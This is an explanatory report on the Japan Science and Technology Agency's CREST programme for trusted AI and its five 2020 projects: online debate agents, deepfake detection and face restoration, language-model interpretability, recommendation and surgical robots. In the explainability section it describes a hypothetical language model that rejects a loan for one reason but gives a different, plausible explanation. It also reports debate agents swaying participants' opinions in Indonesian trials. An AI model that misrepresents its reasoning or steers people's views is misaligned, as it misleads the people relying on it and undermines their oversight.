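# JST CREST Trusted Quality AI: the five team projects selected in fiscal 2020

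## The research area and how the five teams were chosen

Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems is a Japanese research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that people can safely rely on. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body, funds the programme and opened it in fiscal 2020 as a research area of CREST, its scheme of team grants lasting about five and a half years. A research director leads each CREST team and is responsible for the whole project, while lead joint researchers head the team's other groups, often at other universities. Teams with a common theme make up a research area, and one research supervisor chooses and guides them. This area's supervisor is Akiko Aizawa, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo.

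Aizawa selected 12 teams in three yearly rounds. The five teams in the 2020 round worked on AI agents that take part in public debate, AI that explains its judgements in language, fake media (AI-generated video, audio, images or text that can pass as real), recommender systems whose behaviour users can explore, and surgical robots that show how uncertain their AI is.

### The strategic objective

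The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) sets strategic objectives, and JST builds CREST research areas to meet them. "Trusted AI" was one of five objectives for JST's strategic programmes in fiscal 2020. MEXT's *Trusted AI* traces the objective to two government decisions of 2019, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (March) and the AI Strategy 2019 (June). The strategy stressed "Trusted Quality AI" as a way to bring AI into wider use.

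MEXT was concerned that deep learning at the time needed large amounts of labelled training data, gave results that were hard to explain convincingly, could be unfair, and was fragile in cases unlike its training data. It was also concerned that people could falsify the data or spread fake information. The ministry therefore set three targets: new techniques that overcome the limits of current AI, AI systems that are reliable and safe, and trustworthy data together with support for human decisions and consensus. The third target is why the programme includes projects on online debate and fake media as well as surgical robots.

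JST opened two research areas under the objective: the CREST area and *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI*, which was part of its PRESTO scheme for individual researchers and was led by Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University. According to *Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems*, JST's English overview of the CREST area, teams were to define reliability and safety for human-centred AI, work out how to assess them, and then build technology that meets those requirements.

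In slides for prospective applicants, *CREST「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究総括説明*, Aizawa (相澤, 2021) defined the research area broadly, counting almost any advanced and complex information system as an AI system. Aizawa sorted the possible problems by how aware people are of causing them. People may intend the harm, as with security attacks and fakes. Something may go wrong that nobody intended, such as a programming error or an unexpected input. People may also do harm without noticing, because human abilities are limited and human judgement has cognitive and social biases.

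### Selection

JST received 41 applications in 2020. After a review of the written applications, 12 went on to interview and five won grants, about one application in eight. The success rate was lower in the next two rounds, with four of 49 applications funded in 2021 and three of 38 in 2022. These figures come from JST's *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), which Aizawa submitted as supervisor in February 2025 for an evaluation of the whole area.

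Some of the selection criteria apply to every CREST area, and Aizawa added three more. Under the general criteria, a proposal must serve the strategic objective and offer original basic research of international standing. Its director must have a research record, early evidence that the idea can work, and a team in which each lead joint researcher is indispensable.

JST capped each project at 300 million yen over its full term, before indirect costs, and did not use a stage gate, a mid-project review that decides whether a project receives the rest of its money. It expected teams to have trouble hiring, partly because of the pay they could offer, and wanted them to have stable budgets. In exchange, one condition of selection was that applicants set out clear milestones up to the mid-term evaluation. The evaluation could therefore redirect a project, but the project's remaining budget did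 not depend on it.

Applicants also had to state what kind of trustworthiness they meant, how they would assess it, and what difference the work would make to scholarship or society. For the 2021 round, Aizawa wanted this in the summary on the first page of the form, along with who would use the results and how.

Applicants also had to include members from outside computing where a project needed them, whether scholars of ethics, law, philosophy and the social sciences or people from the industries that would use the system. They had to argue that theirs was the best possible team. The five winners met the demand for outside members to different degrees, judging by the lead joint researchers named in JST's *Trusted quality AI systems*, the English list of the 2020 projects. Takayuki Ito's team on public debate includes Susumu Ohnuma, from Hokkaido University's graduate school of humanities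 and human sciences. Kentaro Inui's team on explanation includes Minao Kukita of Nagoya University, who gave the area's seminar on ethics and literacy in the new information environment. Masataka Goto's team on recommendation has the only lead joint researcher from a company, Shinichi Furuya of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, who studies the neurophysiology of music. Kensaku Mori's team on surgical robots is the narrowest, since both of its lead joint researchers come from Mori's own university, Nagoya. One is from the engineering school and the other specializes in robots that assist human movement.

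### The five teams

The institutions below are the research directors' affiliations when JST selected them. The budgets are totals for each whole project as of November 2024, including money JST still planned to spend.

| Research director | Institution | Project title | Grant number | Budget (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takayuki Ito | Kyoto University | HyperDemocracy: Large-scale Consensus Support Platform based on Social Multiagent Systems | JPMJCR20D1 | 387 |
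| Kentaro Inui | Tohoku University | AI systems that can explain by language based on knowledge and reasoning | JPMJCR20D2 | 304 |
| Isao Echizen | National Institute of Informatics | Social information technologies to counter infodemics | JPMJCR20D3 | 321 |
| Masataka Goto | National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology | Building a Trusted Explorable Recommendation Foundation Technology | JPMJCR20D4 | 307 |
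| Kensaku Mori | Nagoya University | Reliable Interventional AI Robotics sharing its ambiguity of AI diagnosis with medical profession | JPMJCR20D5 | 302 |

An infodemic, in the title of Echizen's project, is a flood of false or misleading information that spreads the way an epidemic does.

The five budgets total 1,621 million yen, a little over two fifths of the 3,729 million for all 12 teams, and Ito's is the largest of the 12. All five exceed the 300 million ceiling, probably because JST added money later. Aizawa kept only 15.92 million yen in reserve for the area and, when a team needed more, applied for it in CREST's budget reviews, held about three times a year. Increases approved in those reviews totalled 111.2 million yen across the area over four years.

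JST gave applicants nine examples of suitable research topics, and matched the teams to them in its 2025 report. Inui's team comes under three of the topics, which are combining deep learning with reasoning from knowledge and language, deriving new principles for AI from findings about the brain and cognitive development, and building systems that can explain the grounds of a judgement. Goto's team also comes under the topic of the brain and cognitive development, and both Goto's and Ito's teams come under support for people who have to make decisions or reach agreement. Echizen's team comes under detecting fakes and tampering, and under data processing, which includes removing bias and anonymising records. Mori's team comes under explaining the grounds of a judgement and under robustness in unforeseen cases.

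That leaves two of the nine topics without a team from 2020: AI that learns by interacting with the real world when labelled data are scarce, and quality assurance for a whole AI system rather than just one of its parts. JST chose teams for both in the 2021 and 2022 rounds. The first five teams each took up a particular kind of system or a particular weakness of AI, and JST did not associate any of them with the task of developing a general method of certification.

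### The mid-term evaluation

Twelve area advisers help Aizawa select, guide and evaluate the teams. Ten come from technical fields, including language processing, computer vision, cryptography and software engineering. The other two are Masaki Fukuda, who works on information law, and Yuko Murakami, a philosopher of information. Aizawa and the advisers meet the teams twice a year. Each autumn, Aizawa also meets every research director individually and passes on comments, which the team works into its research plan.

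The same people judged the five projects at their halfway point, in online sessions on 18, 25 and 26 October 2023. JST's published results, *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果*, list Aizawa and the 12 advisers as evaluators, with no external evaluators. All five verdicts were favourable, and each came with requests for the second half. The evaluators had guided the projects for three years and knew them well, which helps with detailed criticism. But their praise carries less weight than outsiders' praise would, because they were judging work they had guided, and Aizawa, as supervisor, had chosen the teams.

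### Trust and trustworthiness

A month later, in comments on the November 2023 area meeting, the advisers raised a more basic problem. Some teams had still not made clear what they meant by "trusted AI", a question every applicant had to answer to win a grant. The comments covered all 12 teams then in the area, and JST did not publish which ones had this problem.

JST responded in 2024 with two rounds of discussion, in four groups that mixed research directors and advisers. In the first round, the participants talked past one another because some teams spoke only of the performance an AI system should reach and did not separate the person who trusts from the system that the person trusts. To clear this up, JST turned to a scheme by Fukushima, a fellow at its Center for Research and Development Strategy who had surveyed research on trust in many fields.

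This scheme distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. Trustworthiness consists of qualities of the AI system that somebody can measure and back with data. Trust is a person's subjective judgement, made with or without evidence, that the system can be relied on. For example, a hospital might measure how often a program finds tumours in scans, and for which patients it tends to miss them. Those figures describe the program's trustworthiness. A doctor who has never seen them may still follow a poor program because its display looks precise, or ignore a good one after a single bad mistake. Improving the program would not correct either error, because both are in the doctor's judgement of it.

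The Japanese word *shinraisei* (信頼性), which appears throughout the area's documents, probably added to the confusion. JST translates it as "reliability" in its English overview, an engineering term meaning that a system keeps working as specified, but as "trustworthiness" in its 2025 report. A team reading the call for proposals could therefore have set out to improve either. According to JST, teams that had aimed only at reliability have begun to shift their goals towards trustworthiness, and many teams found the distinction between trustworthiness and trust easy to accept.

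Performance still matters. JST notes that when a society depends on a system, people's trust in it sometimes depends largely on whether it meets its requirements, so developers cannot handle performance and trust separately. How much each matters varies with the project. For the 2024 discussions, JST sorted the 12 teams by purpose. It put Ito's and Echizen's teams in the group that tackles social problems, and Inui's in the group that studies how AI works inside. Goto's and Mori's teams were in the group working on cooperation between people and AI, which assumes that the AI will sometimes be wrong and that somebody has to notice. None of the five was in the remaining group, which builds AI infrastructure for general use.

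### The evaluation of the whole area

JST had the research area evaluated in early 2025. JST's *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書* rated it "excellent" (優れている). The evaluators praised the balance of the 12 projects and how quickly Aizawa revised research plans once generative AI took off, which nobody had foreseen in 2020. Their examples of notable results came from four teams, all from the 2020 round: Ito's, Inui's, Echizen's and Goto's. They did not single out Mori's team, though they hoped for further progress from research on real-world systems in general.

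The evaluators had two main criticisms. The first was that links between the teams were too weak, although building such links is part of the programme's purpose. They acknowledged that the area had started during the pandemic, when its meetings had to take place online. The second was that some people in the area still assumed, even after the discussions of 2024, that an AI system becomes trusted once its quality improves. The evaluators asked Aizawa to keep challenging this assumption. They also suggested seeking advice from sociologists, policy officials and specialists in AI quality assurance, and asked the area to state, when it presents its results in public, what it means by trust, under what conditions a technique works and how far the technique's guarantees extend.

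The evaluators also counted 530 international and 46 domestic refereed papers, six patent applications and 128 awards. These totals cover all 12 teams, so they don't separately measure the output of the five selected in fiscal 2020.

The five projects began in October 2020 and were due to end in March 2026. In a 2025 report, Aizawa anticipates a final evaluation of the teams from the first two rounds. Searches up to December 2026 found neither this evaluation nor a final report from any of the five projects. JST's database record of the area, *信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術* (2021), lists neither in its version of 26 March 2026. The most recent reports found from the teams are annual reports for fiscal 2024, including those by Ito (伊藤), in *ハイパーデモクラシー*, and Inui (乾), in *知識と推論に基づいて言語で説明できる AI システム*. The latest evaluations found of the individual projects date from October 2023.

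## Public debate with AI agents and defences against fake media

### Ito's team: AI agents in online debate

Takayuki Ito, a computer scientist at Kyoto University, leads the project on public debate. His team is building a social network in which several software agents are always present, act on people's behalf and mediate between them, so that large groups can reach better agreements and decisions. Ito calls this "hyperdemocracy". Shun Shiramatsu's group at Nagoya Institute of Technology mainly builds the systems, while Susumu Ohnuma's group at Hokkaido University and Tokuro Matsuo's at the Advanced Institute of Industrial Technology in Tokyo mainly evaluate the experiments.

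The team runs its discussions on D-Agree, a text-based platform for computers and phones. D-Agree sorts posts using the Issue-Based Information System, an older scheme for structuring decisions, as Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues explain in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (2024). An issue is a question the group has to settle, an idea is a possible answer, and an argument is a reason for or against an idea.

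D-Agree can add a facilitation agent, software that posts in the discussion to draw out contributions. The agent works in a loop:

1. It collects the participants' posts and arranges them as a tree, with replies under the posts they answer.
2. A neural network that reads each sentence both forwards and backwards labels the parts of the tree as issues, ideas, pros or cons.
3. The agent selects a part to respond to. Its settings determine which labels it may select, and it posts about once for every three posts from participants.
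4. It generates a message suited to the label, posts it and starts again.

In an invented example, a town asks its residents what to do with an empty school. One resident writes that older people nearby have nowhere to meet, and the software labels this an issue. Another suggests turning the classrooms into a day centre, which the software files as an idea under that issue. A third objects that the building has no lift, which the software labels a con. After these three posts, the agent can post a question. In its general setting, it might select the day centre and ask what its merits are. In a setting that responds only to issues, it would ask for other ways to give older people a meeting place. It does not offer an opinion about the school in either case.

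Large language models enabled the agents to argue for a position, whereas the older agent could only prompt people for theirs. In the annual report for fiscal 2023, Ito wrote that the team had built its platform to a higher standard than planned and could run experiments with agents that debate in natural sentences. The team has since tried several uses. In one brainstorming system, agents with different roles worked alongside people, and the discussions produced more ideas and topics, with greater variety. At workshops in the city of Saga, a language model organised what residents said aloud while simulated citizens added their own opinions.

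### Use in Afghanistan and Indonesia

When US forces withdrew from Kabul in August 2021, the team and a partner company kept their discussion system running for people in Afghanistan. They hid users' names for safety and collected criticism of the situation, requests for advice and accounts of hardship. According to JST's 2025 report, they also passed the information to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for housing and cities. This emergency use had no comparison group. It showed that people would post on the system in a crisis, but not that the agent helped them agree.

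JST also counts four experiments in Afghanistan and Indonesia, each with between 20 and 200 people. In the annual report for fiscal 2024, Ito describes larger trials in Indonesia, with 300 to 500 people, in which AI agents of differing abilities joined the discussion. Some participants changed their opinions after debating with the agents, and some endorsed opinions the agents had put forward. Ito takes this as a sign that agents are worth including, but it is evidence only that they influence people, which can lead to worse conclusions as well as better ones. When several agents in a discussion debated among themselves, they also got in the way of human participation.

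### The study of ethnic prejudice

The team's most detailed published evidence is the Afghan study by Sahab and colleagues, including Ito and Ohnuma. It tests an old idea in social psychology, that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice under conditions such as equal status and a shared task. Unsupervised contact can make matters worse, so the researchers asked whether a facilitation agent would help.

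The study ran in May and June 2022, under Taliban rule. A recruiting agency in Afghanistan registered 3,021 people, and the researchers kept Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras who lived in the country, were aged 23 to 37, held a degree and had good English. They drew 128 people at random from the 1,226 who qualified, with quotas of 64 Pashtuns, 32 Tajiks and 32 Hazaras. A quarter of the 128 were women. The participants formed 32 single-sex groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two members of another ethnic group. Eight groups had no agent. The other 24 each had an agent with one of three settings, which differed in the kinds of post it responded to.

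Each group spent two hours drafting a proposal on Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days drafting a policy for upgrading informal settlements. Participants saw each other's ethnicity but not each other's names, and knew that the facilitator was software. They answered the same questions before the first discussion and after each one. For prejudice, they chose the closest relationship they would accept with a member of the other group, from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). For anxiety, they rated how they would feel as the only member of their own group in a discussion, on a scale from 1 (relaxed) to 5 (nervous) and on five similar scales.

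| Average score | Before | After two-hour discussion | After three-day discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, with agent (96 people) | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.78 |
| Prejudice, no agent (32 people) | 2.50 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety, with agent | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Anxiety, no agent | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

Prejudice (p = 0.012, partial η² = 0.068) and anxiety (p = 0.040, partial η² = 0.050) both changed differently over time in the two conditions. The partial η² values mean that this difference in trend explains about 7% of the remaining variation in prejudice scores and 5% in anxiety scores. Among people who had the agent, prejudice fell by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.38. They also wrote more during the three-day discussion, averaging 26 ideas and about 1,900 words, compared with 20 ideas and about 1,500 words in the other condition. The agent's setting made no detectable difference.

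Without the agent, the rise in prejudice was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and anxiety was the same at the end as at the start. JST's 2025 report states the result more strongly, saying that prejudice and anxiety fall with the agent and rise without it.

A more serious problem is that, by chance, the people without an agent were less prejudiced at the start. The average starting score for all 128 people was about 2.9, and both conditions ended within 0.13 points of it. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from two unusual starting scores moving back towards the average. Final anxiety was almost identical in the two conditions, at 1.17 and 1.20. The statistical tests also treat the 128 people as independent, although they had spent days talking in groups of four and only eight of those groups had no agent.

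Sahab and colleagues acknowledge that the sample sizes were unequal, the setting was artificial and the participants, who were educated English speakers, do not represent the average Afghan. They did not preregister their analysis because they were unsure whether they could do the research at all. They did not compare the agent with a human facilitator. They took the last measurement as soon as the discussions ended, so the study does not show whether the effect lasts. The agent was of an older kind that follows rules to prompt people, so the result does not carry over to language-model agents that argue.

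Dartmouth's *Reducing Prejudice in War Zones Proves Challenging* (2024) covers another study in Afghanistan, in which prolonged contact did not reduce residents' prejudice towards people displaced from elsewhere in the country. It involved a different kind of contact and a different prejudice, so it does not contradict the team's finding, but it is a reason to expect small effects. Manfredi (2026), who also studied AI agents as facilitators of online contact, described experiments on AI and prejudice as scarce. With little other evidence available, the team's result is best read as a promising first trial that needs repeating with more groups.

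### What counts as a better consensus

Ito and others founded a start-up, AGREEBIT, which sells D-Agree as an online service to local governments, schools and large companies. Ito therefore has a commercial interest in the platform that the Afghan study tested, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the study.

In October 2023, evaluators found the project on course and praised the team's willingness to run field experiments, especially in Afghanistan. They asked the team to clarify what it meant by "better" consensus and group decisions, and how to assess them objectively. The comments JST published also included advice to plan the experiments more systematically.

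In 2024 Kazuhito Mori, Ohnuma, Ito and others on the team developed a way to score the quality of discussions automatically with a language model. They based it on the Discourse Quality Index, a political science method for scoring speeches on criteria such as how fully speakers justify their demands and whether they respect opposing views. Researchers can use it to compare discussions with and without an agent. Because it measures only how people argue, a discussion can score well and still end in deadlock or in a decision that harms people who were not there.

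Ito's team also runs COMPSOC, an international competition in which entrants design voting rules to satisfy simulated voters. The competition scores outcomes, but it compares voting rules rather than real discussions. The team has not yet published a measure that links the quality of a real discussion to the quality of the resulting decision.

### Echizen's team: detecting fake faces

Isao Echizen of the National Institute of Informatics leads the project on fake media. Kazutoshi Sasahara's group at Institute of Science Tokyo studies how information spreads online, and Noboru Babaguchi leads a group at Osaka University. The team studies how people could make convincing fakes, builds tools to detect them or undo their effects, and looks for ways to help people decide when false information is circulating. It has identified ten communication techniques used in propaganda and proposed a method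 for detecting them.

Its detectors look for traces that making a fake leaves in an image, but a detector trained on one kind of fake may learn only the traces of that kind. In *Exploring Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Deepfake Detection*, Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2024) examined whether self-supervised vision transformers were a better starting point. A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. A self-supervised one first learns from ordinary pictures without human labels. One such model, MAE, learns by filling in hidden patches, while the DINO family learns to produce matching descriptions of different crops of the same picture. The researchers then added a simple classifier that outputs the probability that a face is fake.

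They compared two ways of adapting these models. The first trained only the classifier and left the pre-trained network unchanged, while the second also retrained the network's final layers, or blocks. The training set had 100,000 images, 56% of them fake, and a separate test set had 21,000. The fakes came from face-swapping programs and from generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators.

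The main measure is the equal error rate. A detector calls an image fake when its score exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed fakes. The equal error rate is the value at which these two error rates match, so a detector that guesses at random scores 50%. Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the test on 4,500 images, 3,600 of them altered or generated by methods absent from the training set. They class these methods as diffusion-based, after the technique of building an image by removing noise step by step.

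| Detector | Final blocks retrained | Error on familiar kinds of fake | Error on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (conventional network) | 1 | 15.05% | 39.58% |
| EVA-CLIP (transformer trained on captioned images) | 1 | 11.77% | 45.20% |
| MAE | 15 | 6.88% | 37.56% |
| DINOv2 | 11 | 5.63% | 27.61% |

Self-supervised training clearly helped, and so did retraining about half of DINOv2's 24 blocks. With only the last block retrained, its error rate on familiar fakes was higher, at 11.32%. But the best detector made almost five times as many errors on unfamiliar fakes as on familiar ones. Even after the researchers reset its threshold using examples of the new fakes, it caught 93% of those made by one program but only 53% of those made by another.

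These error rates matter more when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 face images, of which 100 are fake. At the lower error rate, the detector would catch about 94 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 557 genuine images. With unfamiliar fakes, it would catch about 72 and wrongly flag more than 2,700. A moderator could use the detector to decide which images to examine first, but not to remove images automatically.

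JST stated in its 2025 report that the team has established the basic technology for detecting sophisticated fakes. The 2024 figures support this only for kinds of fake that the detector has already seen. The generators tested as "new" date from 2019 to 2022, and searches up to December 2026 found no test by the team against more recent ones. The team has studied how to choose fresh examples for continually retraining a detector. This is a sensible response, but a detector maintained this way will always lag behind the latest generator.

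The detector can also show which parts of an image most influenced its output. After retraining, DINOv2 focused on the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth, where face swaps often leave flaws. Nguyen and colleagues attribute its failures on fakes in which only the hair had changed to this same focus.

### Restoring a swapped face

Detection identifies a fake face but does not recover the real one. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposes hiding a description of the face elsewhere in the picture before anyone can tamper with the picture.

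The researchers trained two neural networks together. The "vaccinator" encodes what the face looks like in tiny changes to the hair, neck and background, leaving the face itself untouched. If somebody later swaps the face, the "neutraliser" blanks out the whole face area and rebuilds it from the information hidden around it. The neutraliser never uses the fake face, so the researchers did not need to train it on every method of making one. They blanked out faces during training, treating this as the most extreme alteration possible, and randomly shifted the blanked area and the colours to imitate the distortions of real use.

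Training minimises the sum of three errors:

L = L_imp + L_rev + L_val

The first term, L_imp, measures how visibly the protected image differs from the original. L_rev measures how far the restored face is from the real one. L_val penalises the neutraliser for producing a face when the image contains no hidden information. Without this last term, the network might generate a plausible face from an unprotected picture, and a viewer could mistake it for the real one.

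In tests on 200 samples, the restored faces had an average identity similarity of 0.99 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. A network that reconstructed the face only from its surroundings, without hidden information, scored 0.57. Protecting the videos altered them about as little as good-quality video compression does.

The method works only if the video is processed before the forger gets it, so it cannot help with footage already in circulation or with people generated entirely by AI. Chang and colleagues give 64 by 64 pixels as an example input size, far below the resolution of ordinary video. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the field, describes the method as the only known way to recover a person's true identity from a deepfake video, but adds that it works only on faces seen from the front, does worse in poor light and fails when the forgery substantially changes the pose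 of the head.

### Licensing and the spread of false information

The team has developed its detection research into SYNTHETIQ VISION, a program that automatically classifies face videos as real or fake. The team holds the basic patent and licenses the program for a fee. By October 2023 one Japanese company had used it to launch the country's first commercial service of this kind, and by 2025 JST reported several licensees. The licences are evidence of demand, but JST's reports give no error rates from which to judge the program's accuracy.

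Of the two projects, Echizen's received the more favourable mid-term evaluation. The evaluators praised its papers, public benchmark data, licensing and role in prompting other national projects on fake media. For the second half of the project, they wanted closer links between the groups and a quick response to developments abroad. The 2024 test, published after the evaluation, shows why a quick response matters for detection in particular.

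Sasahara's group studies what happens once false information is online. In a study published in 2025, Wentao Xu, Sasahara and others examined how people and bots (automated accounts) interacted on Twitter and Reddit during the war between Russia and Ukraine, comparing posts in English, Japanese and German. In the annual report for fiscal 2024, Echizen concludes that bots help to spread disinformation and that YouTube has become one of the main platforms for it. Many disinformation posts would pass a deepfake detector because they can make false claims without using fake faces.

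The team designed an experiment called XFinch to test how effectively detection technology helps people who use social media. By the end of fiscal 2024, the team had run a preliminary trial. Searches up to December 2026 found no published outcome.

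## AI that explains its judgements in language

Kentaro Inui's team at Tohoku University wants AI systems to explain their judgements in words, as people do, and to revise the explanation in conversation with someone making a decision. Three other groups work with Inui's. Daisuke Bekki's at Ochanomizu University studies logical theories of meaning, Sadao Kurohashi's at Kyoto University studies dialogue, and Minao Kukita's at Nagoya University studies how people respond to false information and corrections.

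The team first planned to join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts and can therefore list its steps. According to JST's *2020年度年次報告書*, the annual report on the project's first year, Inui's own group began by connecting a neural network to a graph that combined a database of facts with ordinary text. By the *2022年度年次報告書*, this work had produced record scores on several datasets for extracting relations between things mentioned in a text.

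Large language models then became able to write explanations of almost anything, so the harder problem was knowing whether to believe those explanations. The team added a line of research on how these models store knowledge and reason.

### Faithful explanations

JST's *2024年度年次報告書* defines an explanation as faithful if it reflects the reasoning inside the model that led to the answer. A fluent explanation can be unfaithful because a language model writes explanations, like all its text, by predicting likely words, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the words match the computation behind the answer.

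A model might reject a loan application mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but generate an explanation that the applicant's income is too low. The income may be low, so the explanation can be true and sound reasonable, but an applicant who reapplied with a higher income would be rejected again. Such explanations can lead people to trust a system more even though it is no more trustworthy.

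Researchers have to compare the explanation with what happens inside the model to expose the problem, because a closer reading of the explanation would not reveal it. Inui's group started with simple facts whose values are easy to check.

### Finding a birth year inside a model

A language model represents each word or word fragment it processes as a list of numbers, called an internal state. In Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, the list has 5,120 numbers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined whether these states represent quantities such as birth years in an orderly way.

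They took six properties, including birth year, population and latitude, and sampled 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They asked the model about each one and recorded its answer and its internal state at the end of the name, about a third of the way through the network. They then used partial least squares regression, a statistical method, to look for the few directions in the 5,120-dimensional space of internal states that best predicted the answers.

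Seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.

An invented model with only two numbers in its state makes the method easier to follow. Suppose the birth-year direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the regression has found this rule for a state h:

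year = 1900 + 10 × (u · h)

If the state for the philosopher Karl Popper is h = (3, −2), then u · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.2, and the rule gives 1902, the correct year. To move the year, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to the state:

h′ = h + αu

With α = 3, the new state is (4.8, 0.4), u · h′ is 3.2, and the rule gives 1932. If the model uses this direction to answer, its answer should also change to 1932. If the direction only correlates with birth years, the answer should stay at 1902.

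Heinzerling and Inui did this with Llama 2 13B. These are its answers for Popper when they moved the state along the most orderly of the six directions they tried, on a scale where 1 is the largest shift:

| Shift | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 |

The answers change in the right order, but in jumps. For birth years, the rank correlation between shift and answer averaged 0.84 (1 means perfect order) over 100 people not used in the regression.

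The directions are not very specific, however. Moving a state along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly reasonable, since people born later tend to die later, but less closely related properties also changed. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent different quantities on a shared scale from small to large. A "birth year" read from one of these directions may therefore partly reflect size in general.

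### Whether models use the number to reason

A model might use a stored birth year when asked for it but compare two people's ages some other way. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions such as whether Einstein was born before Newton. The work, presented at a conference in 2025, used the newer models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

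The researchers kept only the people and places whose dates or latitudes the model could give correctly, found the directions as before, and shifted the state along them at the end of the second name. If the model compares two stored years, changing one enough should reverse its answer. For births and deaths, these shifts reversed answers much more often than shifts in a random direction. The shifts worked only in roughly the first half of the network's layers, which suggests that the model had already used the number before the later layers.

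The difference was smaller for latitude. Even with the best wording, Llama 3 answered only 56% of the latitude questions correctly, compared with about 75% for births and deaths. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so 56% was close to guessing, and there was little reasoning for a change in wording to disrupt.

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models first retrieve both numbers and then compare them. Their measure doesn't fully establish this, because it counts every changed answer as a success, whether or not the new answer fits the shifted year. They also did not examine how much the result depends on the size of the shift. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect comparisons, but weaker evidence for the two-step process.

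Both studies used questions with answers of about one word, so neither compared a written explanation with the process inside the model. They provide a way to find a fact inside the model and check whether it affects the answer, which is part of what such a comparison would need.

### Shortcuts in step-by-step reasoning

*First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) studied written reasoning. In one of its puzzles, Peggy has five apples, Walter has two more than Peggy, Judy's mother has three fewer than Peggy, and Judy has two more than Walter. To work out that Judy has nine, a model needs only Peggy's five and Walter's seven. Judy's mother is irrelevant, but a model that looks for words matching the question may include her anyway.

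The researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school mathematics problems and counted how often that sentence appeared in the model's working.

| Model | Ordinary irrelevant sentence | Sentence repeating a name from the question |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4 | 21.1% | 35.5% |

Aoki and colleagues then wrote artificial puzzles with five steps. They gave each model the correct steps up to some point and recorded whether it continued with the right sentence or a tempting wrong one. With many steps left, the models generally chose the wrong sentence more than half the time, which is worse than chance. This happened less often closer to the answer, a pattern clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They infer that the models can look only a few steps ahead and rely on shortcuts when the goal is further off.

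This matters for explanations because a reader who finds Judy's mother in a worked solution will assume that she is relevant to the answer. The solution may still reach nine, so checking the final number would not reveal the shortcut. But Aoki and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote, so the experiment does not identify the mechanism inside them.

### What feed-forward blocks do

Many attempts to explain a language model's output use attention maps, which show how strongly each word influenced the others. In each layer, attention brings information from other words into each word's state, and a feed-forward network then processes each state separately. The feed-forward network holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters, but attention maps usually leave it out.

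Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found a way to include them. They rewrote a layer's output for word i as a sum of contributions from all the words, plus a constant:

y_i = Σ_j F_i(x_j) + b

The length of the vector F_i(x_j) measures how much word j influenced word i. One step in the feed-forward network does not split into a sum, so the researchers used integrated gradients, a technique that divides a function's output among its inputs so that the shares add up exactly.

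They compared the maps before and after the feed-forward network and scored how much the ranking of influences changed, with 0 meaning no change. The average score was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, two older language models. The networks often strengthened links between fragments of the same word, or between words in a set phrase.

The surrounding parts of the layer then undid much of this change. One connection adds the old state to the network's output, and in most layers the old state was more than twice as large as that output. A normalisation step also shrank the few dimensions that held most of the change. When the researchers left out the 1% of dimensions that this step shrinks most, the change fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. An attention map that leaves out the feed-forward network is therefore incomplete, but probably less misleading than the network's size would suggest.

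None of these four studies tested a model from 2025 or 2026. The birth-year result has the best support, because El-Shangiti and colleagues found similar directions in three newer models. The shortcut rates are probably the most dated, since GPT-4 already used the sentence with the matching name about half as often as GPT-3.5. The feed-forward study covered BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and OPT, the last two in versions with only about 120 million parameters each. Kobayashi and colleagues left larger and newer models, such as Mistral, to future work.

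### Reasoning that people can check

The team also built JEMHopQA, a dataset for testing explanations. Each of its 1,179 Japanese questions requires a model to combine facts from Wikipedia, and the dataset includes the facts behind each answer. One question is whether the film *My Neighbor Totoro* came out before *Castle in the Sky*. The dataset lists the release years, 1988 and 1986, and the answer "no".

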